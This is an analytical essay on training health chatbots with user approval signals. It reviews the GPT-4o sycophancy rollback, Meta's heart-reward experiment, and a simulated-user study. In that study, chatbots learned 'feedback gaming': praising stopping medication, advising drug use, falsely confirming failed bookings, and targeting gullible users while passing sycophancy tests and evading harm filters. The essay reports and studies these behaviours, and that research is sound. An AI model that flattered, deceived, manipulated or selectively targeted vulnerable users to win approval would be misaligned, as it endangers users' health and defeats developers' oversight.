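Some of the replies users shared online closely resemble the reassuring reply about blood-pressure tablets. In *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken reported for BBC News that a Reddit user who told ChatGPT about their decision to stop taking their medication said it answered, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on the case. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) also describes Reddit users sharing accounts of how the chatbot cheered on people who said they had stopped their medications. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* mentions a more alarming message from a user who had stopped medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly praised this person for speaking their truth.

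It is hard to know how many of these messages came from patients. According to VentureBeat's *Ex OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025), an account that comments on AI wrote one widely shared message about stopping medication as an example prompt. The prompt is still a fair test of the model, since a patient could type the same words, but it is not evidence that anyone came to harm. The Reddit user had apparently made the decision before asking. The reports also don't show how the previous version would have replied to the same messages, so they don't establish that the update was to blame.

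### How sure is OpenAI about the cause?

OpenAI is sure that it added the thumbs signal, but less sure what effect the signal had. The same update changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the changes may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback likely amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

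OpenAI's point about the primary reward fits the tablet example, in which the reassuring reply won once approval had enough weight. But OpenAI doesn't give the weights, or report how the model would have behaved with the other changes but without the thumbs signal, which would test the diagnosis directly.

Other accounts of the cause differ. On the Monday of the rollback, an OpenAI designer quoted by VentureBeat blamed a system message with unintended effects. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges users had liked, a firmer conclusion than the company published. They also report that the version OpenAI went back to, a March update known as GG, was one of the versions that chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. Some of the sycophancy therefore predated the April update. It may still have come from users' reactions,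 because *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down as part of how OpenAI generally teaches its models.

The sycophancy may have come from something other than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on where sycophancy starts. One earlier study found it in models that had not yet had any feedback training, but the finding did not hold for OpenAI's models at that stage. Another study of a public dataset of people's choices between replies found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. A company that stopped training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could therefore still end up with a sycophantic model.

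For health apps, the GPT-4o case is good evidence that a model can please users in tests and still be unsafe to release, but weaker evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta's study is easier to interpret, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of the same model that differed only in the weight given to users' reactions. They started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and used three reward models. One predicted which replies expert annotators would find more helpful, one detected unsafe replies, and one predicted whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a "moderate" version and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one.

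In each training step, the model wrote four replies to a prompt, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. They then randomly assigned real users of Meta's chatbot to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
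| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gain in hearts was large relative to the baseline but tiny as a share of all replies. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of the baseline's replies, or 1,000 in a million. The moderate version earned about 97 more per million, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187, and the aggressive version earned about 280 more. For more than 998,000 replies per million, there is no record of what users thought. The intervals were calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

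Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The gap between two scores is more useful, because it predicts how often annotators would prefer one reply to the other. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, so annotators should prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. They should prefer it to the moderate version's reply about 52% of the time. These average losses are modest, but they could hide a few prompts where the reply got much worse. The rise in unsafe replies amounts to about one more for every 70 prompts in the safety set.

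### What changed in the replies

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the trained model began to produce farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, it answered a greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat. In another, the aggressive version answered several turns of gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues did not see this repetition in the moderate version, though its goodbyes also nearly tripled.

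Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In a health assistant, this drop would matter more than the goodbyes. *When Both Sides Adapt* describes how a model can raise its score by changing what users ask, for example by replying in ways that make them less likely to attempt something difficult. Ending a conversation early could have a similar effect, because a user who has said goodbye won't ask questions whose honest answers are unwelcome.

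The heart model also sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down. Han and colleagues tried to filter unsafe examples out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they left the data mostly as it was and relied on the separate safety reward. A health assistant often has to refuse requests, such as when a user asks for a dose of a drug and it knows nothing about why they need it. An app that trained on hearts or thumbs without a separate safety reward would have nothing to counteract low scores for those refusals.

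The heart model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style. But changing a model's tone may also affect its accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models to sound warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 points when the user stated a belief. That training targeted warmth directly and did not use hearts, so the figures don't carry over to Meta's models. They do make it risky to assume that training a health assistant to be more cheerful changes only its tone.

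### The case for using hearts

Han and colleagues argue that hearts are a useful training signal as long as other rewards balance them, because expert annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote and may not judge responses by what ordinary users care about. In their data, hearts tended to align with helpfulness but conflict with safety. Giving the heart reward a weight of 0.1 produced more hearts with a small loss on other measures. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts, the heart model's average score for each version had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts when that version went live. A developer could therefore use the model to spot an unpopular update before release, alongside tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn that, on its own, it would mainly reward a positive tone.

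This argument is reasonable for a general chatbot. The 0.95 correlation shows that the model predicts heart reactions well, which is all it was built to do. The researchers could find a safe weight by trying several, because anybody can notice a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye. But false reassurance about tablets reads like a good reply, so with a health assistant the same search might lead to a weight that produces plenty of it.

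Han and colleagues based their claim that hearts reflect something lasting on a correlation between hearts and retention, or continued use, among new users. They report no retention figures from the live test, and even a rise in retention would not show that users were better off. They list retention and trust as signals to explore next, and suggest replacing the weighted sum with a rule that counts hearts only when a reply already scores high on helpfulness.

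Hearts also differ from thumbs, since a thumbs-down would have separated disliked replies from ignored ones. Meta's later work with character chatbots did include thumbs, but the results were no more encouraging. Besides the bias towards goodbyes, Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied a lot between topics such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the topic alone. The model also relied too much on how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. In a health app, such a model might give a low score to everything the assistant tells a frightened patient.

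Removing a bias from the reward doesn't always remove it from the trained model. Nie and colleagues stripped emojis from the text their reward model saw, so that it could not reward them. The trained model's emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. An assistant might similarly pick up a user's casual attitude to taking their medication, though the experiment didn't test this.

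### Training on simulated users

OpenAI and Meta both combined users' reactions with other rewards. Williams and colleagues studied what happens when approval is the only reward. They found *feedback gaming*, their term for obtaining positive feedback by harmful means, such as deceiving or manipulating the person who gives it.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeated the following cycle:

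1. The chatbot holds conversations with simulated users. A language model had written their opening messages in advance, about 128,000 in total.
2. Another language model puts itself in the user's place and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest count as having no reaction.
4. KTO trains the chatbot on those labels, and the next cycle uses the updated chatbot.

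Most runs sampled 160 conversations per environment in each cycle, which yielded about ten thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down. The researchers stopped when the ratings levelled off and examined the version with the highest ratings, as a company would.

The experiments used four settings. In *therapy-talk*, users describe something harmful they are tempted to do, such as smoking, drinking, taking drugs, gambling or committing violence. One user is a 49-year-old who has smoked for over 25 years, has just learned he has high blood pressure and wonders whether it is too late to quit. These users give high ratings to replies that support the temptation. In *action-advice*, users are unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, and one of the eight topics is neglecting medication. In *booking-assistance*, users want to book a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool always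 fails, and only the chatbot can see the error. In *political-questions*, users like replies that share their politics.

The original chatbot behaved well except for some lapses in action-advice. After a few cycles, harmful behaviour appeared in every setting, and it became more extreme as training went on. In therapy-talk, the chatbot stopped mentioning the consequences of what users wanted to do and encouraged users to go ahead. When one simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, thought of stealing medication to sell, the trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid notice.

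In action-advice, the trained chatbot left out the risks, and many more of the simulated users went ahead. Williams and colleagues give no separate result for medication, but this setting is the closest of the three to the case of the user who stopped their tablets. In booking-assistance, the chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through, carried on as if nothing had happened, or talked users out of booking. In political-questions, it tended to agree with users even before training, and afterwards it endorsed even the most extreme views.

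The same result also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and, less reliably, with a simpler method that trains only on the best conversations. All these models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but when they trained over conversations of up to ten turns, training was unstable and the behaviour was not clearly worse than with one or two turns.

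### Targeting a few users

It seems unlikely that most people in a therapy-like conversation would reward a chatbot for urging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues agreed, so they ran therapy-talk again with a mixture of users. "Gameable" users still gave high ratings to encouragement of the harmful behaviour, while the others gave them to replies that discouraged it. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on its advice and the others as independent.

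Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm with them and behaved properly with everyone else. In one comparison from a run with 10% gameable users, a man three days off methamphetamine is exhausted and afraid of losing his job. The chatbot told him to take a small hit to get through the week when his profile described him as dependent on its guidance. When the profile instead described him as willing to examine his addiction, the chatbot praised him for staying clean and suggested exercise or meditation.

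An invented example shows why 2% of users can be enough. Suppose each user gives an 8 to the kind of reply they want and a 3 to the other kind. A chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.9. One that encourages harm with everyone averages 3.1, so training would never settle there. But one that encourages harm only with the 2% who are gameable averages 8. As long as the model can tell the users apart, harming the gameable ones doesn't lower the ratings from everyone else. A smaller minority shrinks the gain but doesn't eliminate it. The developer would see the average rating rise by 0.1 and probably welcome it.

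The chatbot could learn to target gameable users without being told that they were gullible. Williams and colleagues varied the clues in runs where half the users were gameable. When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with gameable users preferring red and the others blue, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When the users' opening messages were identical, it had to infer from the rest of the conversation whether a user was gameable. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others, whom it had apparently misidentified as gameable.

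A health assistant usually has more information about its users than their favourite colour. This may include their age, their diagnoses and how often they have skipped their tablets, and some of those facts could well predict who clicks thumbs-up on reassurance. Personalisation is a selling point of such apps, and in this experiment it was the same process as targeting.

### Attempts to prevent it

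Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples of good and bad replies to sensitive requests, taken from public safety datasets, to every training cycle. This made little difference to the harm in therapy-talk, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. This is probably because the examples taught the model how to answer general safety questions, while the simulated users kept rewarding it for something else in therapy-talk.

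Their second remedy was a filter. Before each round of training, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, removed the conversations it classified as harmful. They tried a short general instruction, a long list of principles, a harm score from 1 to 5 with a cut-off at 2, and a version that kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the method failed in two ways.

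In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the bad conversations. The chatbot still became harmful because borderline conversations got through, and training on them was enough to lead it to replies the filter would have rejected. An app developer might have the same problem with the tablets. A filter would catch "you don't need them" but could pass "listening to your body is important", and a model trained on enough liked replies of the second kind might move towards the first.

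The filter missed much of the harm in booking-assistance and action-advice. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking at all, by raising doubts about the weather or the destination, so that the booking tool's errors never came up. This happened even though the filter's prompt stated that users could not see those errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Williams and colleagues consider the new behaviour harder to detect than the lie, which a user would eventually discover at the airport.

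Having the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying didn't help either. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, according to the profile, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine. Only one of 20 sampled replies advised against it, and this was the only time the researchers saw written reasoning change the chatbot's advice.

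### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original.

The content of the tests explains much of this. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions drops when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. The second checks whether the model's feedback on an argument, a poem or a piece of mathematics gets kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. A chatbot can answer quiz questions correctly despite such remarks and still tell someone to have a cigarette, because encouraging a temptation requires no factual error. The toxicity test checks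 for offensive language, but the harmful replies were warm and supportive.

Targeting makes the behaviour even harder to detect. The test questions include no user profile, so they don't trigger the behaviour the model learned for gameable users. Even a test with the right kind of question would average over many cases and could miss a change that affects 2% of them.

The behaviour spread to topics that the models had not trained on, and sometimes to other settings. For instance, the model trained on action-advice made deceptive claims about bookings. Adding safety data improved the test scores but left therapy-talk about as harmful as before. This made the problem worse in one respect, because a developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

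Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting the model's replies to the kinds of conversations it was trained on. Only the developer can do that, since outsiders don't have those conversations. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process in April 2025 and has said it will add one. This evidence suggests that such a test would be much more likely to catch bad advice about medication if it included questions about medication from users who hope for a particular answer.

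### Would real users reward these replies?

An obvious weakness of the experiment is that the researchers decided what the users would like. In the overspending conversations, they specified that a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The experiment can therefore test whether training leads a chatbot to find and exploit such a preference, but not how many people have it. Action-advice is even more artificial, because users who took the harmful step always had a good experience and rated the chatbot accordingly. A language model also did most of the grading of harm.

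The thumbs-up and thumbs-down were artificial too, and real ones are scarcer and noisier. The researchers derived them from ratings because language models were bad at imitating people who react only occasionally. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations always got a thumbs-up, even if the simulated users had disliked every conversation, and every conversation had a chance of being rated.

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, and they don't claim to measure how often it does. Their main reply, based on the 2% result, is that their argument holds even if only a few users give feedback that rewards harm, and it is hard to believe that there are none. They add that an experiment with real people would mean repeatedly deploying a chatbot that might encourage drug use, which would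 be expensive and possibly unethical. As evidence from people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers. They expect users to be easier to game than paid annotators, because a model has some information about the user it is talking to and usually none about the annotator.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, a study of how models go wrong when they compete for an audience, El and Zou (2025) consider training with simulated users promising and cite work in which language models reproduced aspects of human thinking. This gives some support to simulating people in general, but it doesn't establish that someone with high blood pressure would click thumbs-up on being told to relax about it.

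The reports from OpenAI and Meta fill part of the gap by confirming that real reactions can favour flattery, farewells and cheerfulness over substance. They do not test for targeting, because they describe averages over all users or over topics, and targeting hardly moves the average in the invented example above.

A real system's size partly determines how easily it could learn to target people. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and everyone reacts to 0.1% of messages, the rate for hearts at Meta. Gameable users would then supply 20 reactions per million messages. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to Gerken, so at one message each per week it would collect 10,000 such reactions a week. A health app with 10,000 users who each receive 30 messages a month would collect six a month. Williams and colleagues needed only about ten thumbs-up per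 environment in each cycle, but those were the best of 160 rated conversations, and their simulated users were consistent in what they liked. A small app would probably learn to target people much more slowly from its own data, unless people who want to hear that they can stop their tablets make up more than 2% of its users or react to more than 0.1% of messages.

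## Do people reject advice that would help them, and when are they right to?

Williams and colleagues decided in advance what their simulated users would like. Real people also give higher ratings to chatbots that take their side, and in experiments about personal quarrels, chatbots that did so made people less willing to apologise. It is much less clear how often people reject health advice that would help them. The best-known clinical finding, that satisfied patients die sooner, is only an association, and later work casts doubt on the usual explanation for it. People can have good reasons to reject advice, and patients are entitled to refuse treatment even when the advice is right.

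### Chatbots that take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of the experiments used stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose four stories in which the forum had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants imagined being the writer and read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

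The table gives the difference that endorsement made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Stories, with the tone also varied | Stories, with the stated author also varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
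| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after endorsement. The researchers controlled which reply each person got, so the replies caused this difference.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral group, so they can't separate a liking for praise from a dislike of blame. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Similarly, someone who has already stopped taking their tablets could easily read a health assistant's neutral reply, such as "It's your decision whether to take the tablets", as permission.

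The outcomes were mostly intentions, measured straight after one conversation. The "right" answer to each story was only the majority view on a forum, and apologising isn't always good for the person who does it. The right answer is easier to judge for the tablets, because there is medical evidence about what happens to people with untreated high blood pressure.

How much a shift in seven-point ratings changes the share of thumbs-up depends on the lowest rating at which people would click thumbs-up. Suppose ratings of the critical chatbot follow a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and people click thumbs-up if they would have given at least a 5. Half of them approve. If endorsement moves the whole curve up by 0.46 points, as in the live chats, the approval rate rises to 62%. The curve and the cut-off are invented, but the example shows that a modest shift in ratings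 can become a sizeable gap in approval, which the training methods described earlier would act on.

In a study published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, Hall and Hart had 438 participants each pick a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, one challenged it, and one ran on a popular model's default settings, with no instructions to agree or disagree. Lee (2026) describes the design in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on the research. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that explored their own thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

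That last result fits another finding by Cheng and colleagues. They tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier and found that, on average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of forum posts where the community had blamed the writer, and they endorsed 47% of actions from a list that included deception and self-harm.

Hall and Hart's participants *felt* they had learned more, and longer replies suggest effort, but as Lee points out, the study didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. It does show that the same conversation can score badly on enjoyment and well on learning. Whether someone gave it a thumbs-down would depend on which of the two they had in mind.

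Validation and one-sided information usually come together, but they seem to have different effects. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment with 1,183 participants in which some chatbots only validated or disputed people's views, while others also supplied facts. Validation made the chatbots more enjoyable, while one-sided facts changed people's attitudes. If that holds for health, an assistant could provide much of the same enjoyment by validating people, without leaving out the facts they need.

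All these experiments concern opinions or quarrels, where people have a strong interest in being right. The user who stopped their tablets is in a similar position, because they have already made a decision and hope the assistant will approve. Someone who asks whether a new rash needs treatment has no decision to defend and may well prefer the accurate answer. The results probably apply best when the user has already acted or clearly wants a particular answer. People do act on such conversations. Lee also cites a South Korean government survey in which 17.8% of 449 people who had used AI for psychological counselling said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice.

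### Do satisfied patients do worse?

Medicine has much longer experience with ratings. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. It asked them how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and how they rated their care overall. The researchers sorted people into four groups by satisfaction and compared what happened to them later.

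The most satisfied quarter of participants had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission in the following year than the least satisfied quarter, and 9% higher spending on prescription drugs. The most satisfied were also slightly less likely to visit an emergency department. The researchers had death records covering 36,428 of the participants, 1,396 of whom died during an average follow-up of 3.9 years. At any given time, the risk of death was 26% higher in the most satisfied group than in the least satisfied (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53).

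This is an association, and it may arise because very ill people rely on their doctors more and feel more grateful to them. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, earlier use of health care and several measures of health. When they excluded people who had poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the hazard ratio rose to 1.44. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation but doesn't rule out illness as an explanation. The eight chronic diseases they counted did not include cancer, although earlier spending and self-rated health would capture some of its effect.

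According to The PCC, critics pointed to conflicting studies that linked higher satisfaction with better outcomes, including fewer deaths in hospital. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review, sets Fenton and colleagues' result beside a study in which patients satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. *Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care* found that among 17 Saudi hospitals, those with better patient ratings tended to have fewer readmissions (a correlation of −0.33) and fewer urinary infections from catheters (−0.39).

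These studies don't show that pleasing patients makes them healthier, either. A hospital with enough nurses can answer call bells quickly, which pleases patients, and also keep catheters clean, which prevents infections. Ana and Ben's different circumstances likewise produced a correlation that didn't show what effect a message had.

Fenton and colleagues suggested how patient satisfaction could do harm. Patients often ask for tests or treatments that have little or no benefit, doctors often agree, and patients whose doctors agree tend to be more satisfied. The extra care exposes them to side effects and complications. One study they cite found that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain. Tying doctors' pay to satisfaction is a fairly close human parallel to training a chatbot on approval.

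Later work found little support for the idea that unnecessary care earns better ratings. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* compared groups of patients who had received different amounts of low-value care from their primary care doctors. Groups that received more did not consistently give better ratings. The only notable difference was that they complained more about appointments running late, by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. This study is also correlational, and it doesn't settle how patients react when a doctor refuses a request, because most people who don't get an unnecessary scan never asked for one.

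Fenton and colleagues cite several studies in which patients stayed satisfied after a doctor refused their request, provided that the doctor addressed the concern behind it. For instance, a doctor who declines to prescribe antibiotics for a cold can explain that they don't work on viruses, suggest something for the sore throat and say which symptoms would justify another visit. These conversations take longer, which is a serious constraint in a busy clinic but much less of one for a chatbot.

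The clinical studies don't establish that satisfaction is bad for patients. They also asked patients to judge a year of care or a hospital stay, whereas a thumbs-up judges a single piece of advice. Four of the five questions in Fenton and colleagues' measure asked about listening, explaining, respect and time, so a doctor could score well on those four while giving unwelcome advice, such as telling a patient to restart their tablets.

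### The case for believing a thumbs-down

Developers should be wary of discounting negative reactions to good advice, because "good" usually means good in the developer's opinion, and the user often knows things that the assistant doesn't.

The user's doctor may have told them to stop the tablets, for example. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users who mention stopping did so on medical advice, and half of them give the firm reply a thumbs-down because it tells them to make a pointless phone call. Of the other 800, 20% give it a thumbs-down because they don't want to hear it. Of the resulting 260 thumbs-downs, 100 (38%) come from people who are right that the advice doesn't apply to them. If the developer discounted every thumbs-down as a dislike of bad news, they would miss that the assistant fails to ask whether a doctor already knows.

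Advice can also be correct but useless, for example when the user can't afford the refill or the message arrives during a work meeting. Some advice is so preachy that people stop reading before they reach the useful part.

Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance over Style*, studied what people dislike about coaching chatbots. They interviewed 11 professional coaches in sleep, fitness and life coaching, and then built five chatbots on the same Google model. Four of them combined one of two sets of coaching instructions with one of two ways of running the conversation:

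- The *base* instructions told the chatbot to ask questions to gather context. The *expert* instructions followed the coaches' advice more closely, asking about the person's purpose, limits, preferences and obstacles, and using motivational language.
- An *interrogative* chatbot kept asking questions and made few suggestions. A *facilitative* one checked at each turn whether it was time to recommend something or to finish.

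The fifth, *directive* chatbot had only a simple prompt to act as a health coach, and it mostly gave suggestions. Each of the 31 participants chose a problem they cared about, such as poor sleep or too much social media. They discussed it with all five chatbots in random order (155 conversations in total) and ranked the chatbots.

The expert instructions produced both the most popular chatbot and the least popular one. With the facilitative style, 61% of participants ranked the expert chatbot first or second, compared with only 3% with the interrogative style. In the interrogative style, 71% of the expert chatbot's conversations ended in a forced way. One participant complained that a chatbot had gone off topic and had to be brought back. Participants liked expert coaching when it made progress, so they were rejecting the long series of questions, and it is hard to say they were wrong.

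Three of the coaches then rated all 155 transcripts, using the same questions as the participants. Srinivas and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly, and treated anything above 0.4 as fair. Agreement between coaches and participants was 0.52 on how usable the chatbot was, 0.48 on how well it worked with the person and 0.48 on goal setting, so users' ratings reflected much of the experts' judgment. A language model that rated the same transcripts agreed with users less closely, scoring 0.21, 0.16 and 0.41 on the same three measures.

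Agreement between coaches and participants was much worse, at 0.25, on questions about *motivational interviewing*, a counselling method that helps people explore their mixed feelings about a change instead of telling them to make it. Participants were also less satisfied when they felt that a chatbot had helped them explore the motivation behind their goal. Satisfaction was 0.15 points lower for each extra point on that question, and 0.16 points higher for each extra point of confidence about changing their behaviour.

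This could be a case of people disliking something that helps them. Srinivas and colleagues favour another explanation, that it was a side effect of the unpopular interrogative expert chatbot, which asked a lot about motivation. The study can't show which explanation is right because the researchers didn't follow up on whether anyone slept better or exercised more. It was also small, and nearly all the participants were under 45.

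Asking "What made you stop?" about the tablets would be worth some irritation, because the answer would distinguish the man of 55 who thinks they are pointless from the woman of 84 who felt dizzy on them. But in the same message, the assistant should also advise the user to call the prescriber or pharmacist. Five rounds of questions first would annoy both users, and the man, whose blood pressure is 180 over 100, might leave before he got the advice.

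Agreement can also be useful. Researchers at MIT IDE suggest that people with little confidence or expertise may benefit from relying more on a sycophantic chatbot, while people who already rely on it too much may not. They are running an experiment to test this. The 84-year-old woman might hesitate to bother her doctor about dizziness. If the assistant told her she was right to take it seriously, she might be more likely to call.

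### Who has the authority to decide?

A developer that knew why each user had clicked thumbs-down would still have to decide how much weight to give those reasons. Medical ethics, the philosophical objection to paternalism and an economic model of inconsistent preferences can lead to different answers.

An adult who is capable of making the decision can refuse medical treatment, even if refusing will shorten their life. Doctors call this *informed refusal* when the patient understands the treatment's benefits and the risks of declining it. The man of 55 is free to stay off his tablets, and the assistant should not threaten or deceive him into taking them. But his refusal is informed only if he knows that high blood pressure can cause a stroke without any warning symptoms. He can learn this from the firm reply but not from the reassuring one. His right to refuse the tablets doesn't entitle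 him to have the assistant tell him, or anyone else, that stopping is safe.

A thumbs-down is a poor substitute for an informed refusal, because nobody has checked that the user understood the risk or even read the whole message. A thumbs-down can also affect other users. A doctor whose patient refuses a drug still offers it to the next patient who needs it, but if thousands of thumbs-downs train an assistant to stop giving firm advice, the next user may never hear about the risk and so can't make an informed choice.

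*Paternalism* means interfering with people's choices for their own good, and a developer who overrides users' reactions can be accused of it. The charge is serious because the developer can attribute any complaint, even a correct one, to present bias, dislike of bad news or mistaken beliefs. The developer may also have motives of its own. Advice such as "Contact your doctor" protects a company from lawsuits whether or not it helps the user, and a company that ignores complaints about it can claim to be acting for the user's benefit.

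The firm reply isn't paternalistic, though, because it tells users the truth and leaves the decision to them. If anything, the reassuring reply is more paternalistic, because it withholds a fact on the assumption that users would rather not know it. An assistant could more fairly be called paternalistic for what it might do next. If the 84-year-old woman has discussed the risks with her doctor and decided to stay off the tablets, daily reminders to restart them would be pestering. Treating her dizziness as an excuse would also put the assistant's idea of her welfare above her own, even though all three standards of welfare allow for her decision.

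Philosophers often distinguish *soft* paternalism, which intervenes when a choice rests on ignorance or isn't fully voluntary, from *hard* paternalism, which overrides an informed choice. On that view, the assistant could reasonably press the man a little, perhaps by asking whether he knows that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. It would not be justified in pressing the woman once she has the facts.

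Economists suggest that a user's own preferences may conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model users of online media as having two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective. The platform in their model aims to make users happy but can see only what they do. People stay longer when the content is more valuable to them, but also when it is merely harder to stop using. Longer sessions therefore don't show whether the platform is making people happier, and some changes raise use while making users worse off. Users who realise this may eventually quit.

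The model is about time spent on a platform, but a quick tap on a thumb can also express an impulse. The model also helps answer the charge of paternalism, because a developer who sides with a user's reflective preferences is deferring to the user. If the man set up the app last month to help him keep taking his tablets, the firm reply serves a goal he chose, and his irritation today doesn't cancel that goal.

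That reply fails if he never wanted to take the tablets. If he has thought about it calmly and concluded that they are pointless, his preferences are consistent but his belief is false. He needs information, and the model of inconsistent preferences doesn't help explain his case. The woman's preferences may be consistent too, if she dislikes the tablets both in the moment and on reflection. A developer who decides without asking that a user's thumbs-down was "impulsive" is again explaining away a complaint.

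Informed refusal gives the most workable rule for the blood-pressure case. The assistant should make sure users know what they risk by stopping and what they can do about it, then accept their decision. The model of inconsistent preferences adds a reason to remind people of goals they have set, as long as they can change those goals. Under either approach, users' reactions should not determine whether the assistant states the risk.

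### Goal, content and delivery

A user can reject the advice's goal, its content or the way the assistant words it, and the user's authority differs in each case. The table gives invented examples of objections that might lead a user to give the firm reply a thumbs-down.

| What the user rejects | Possible objection | Who can judge it | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
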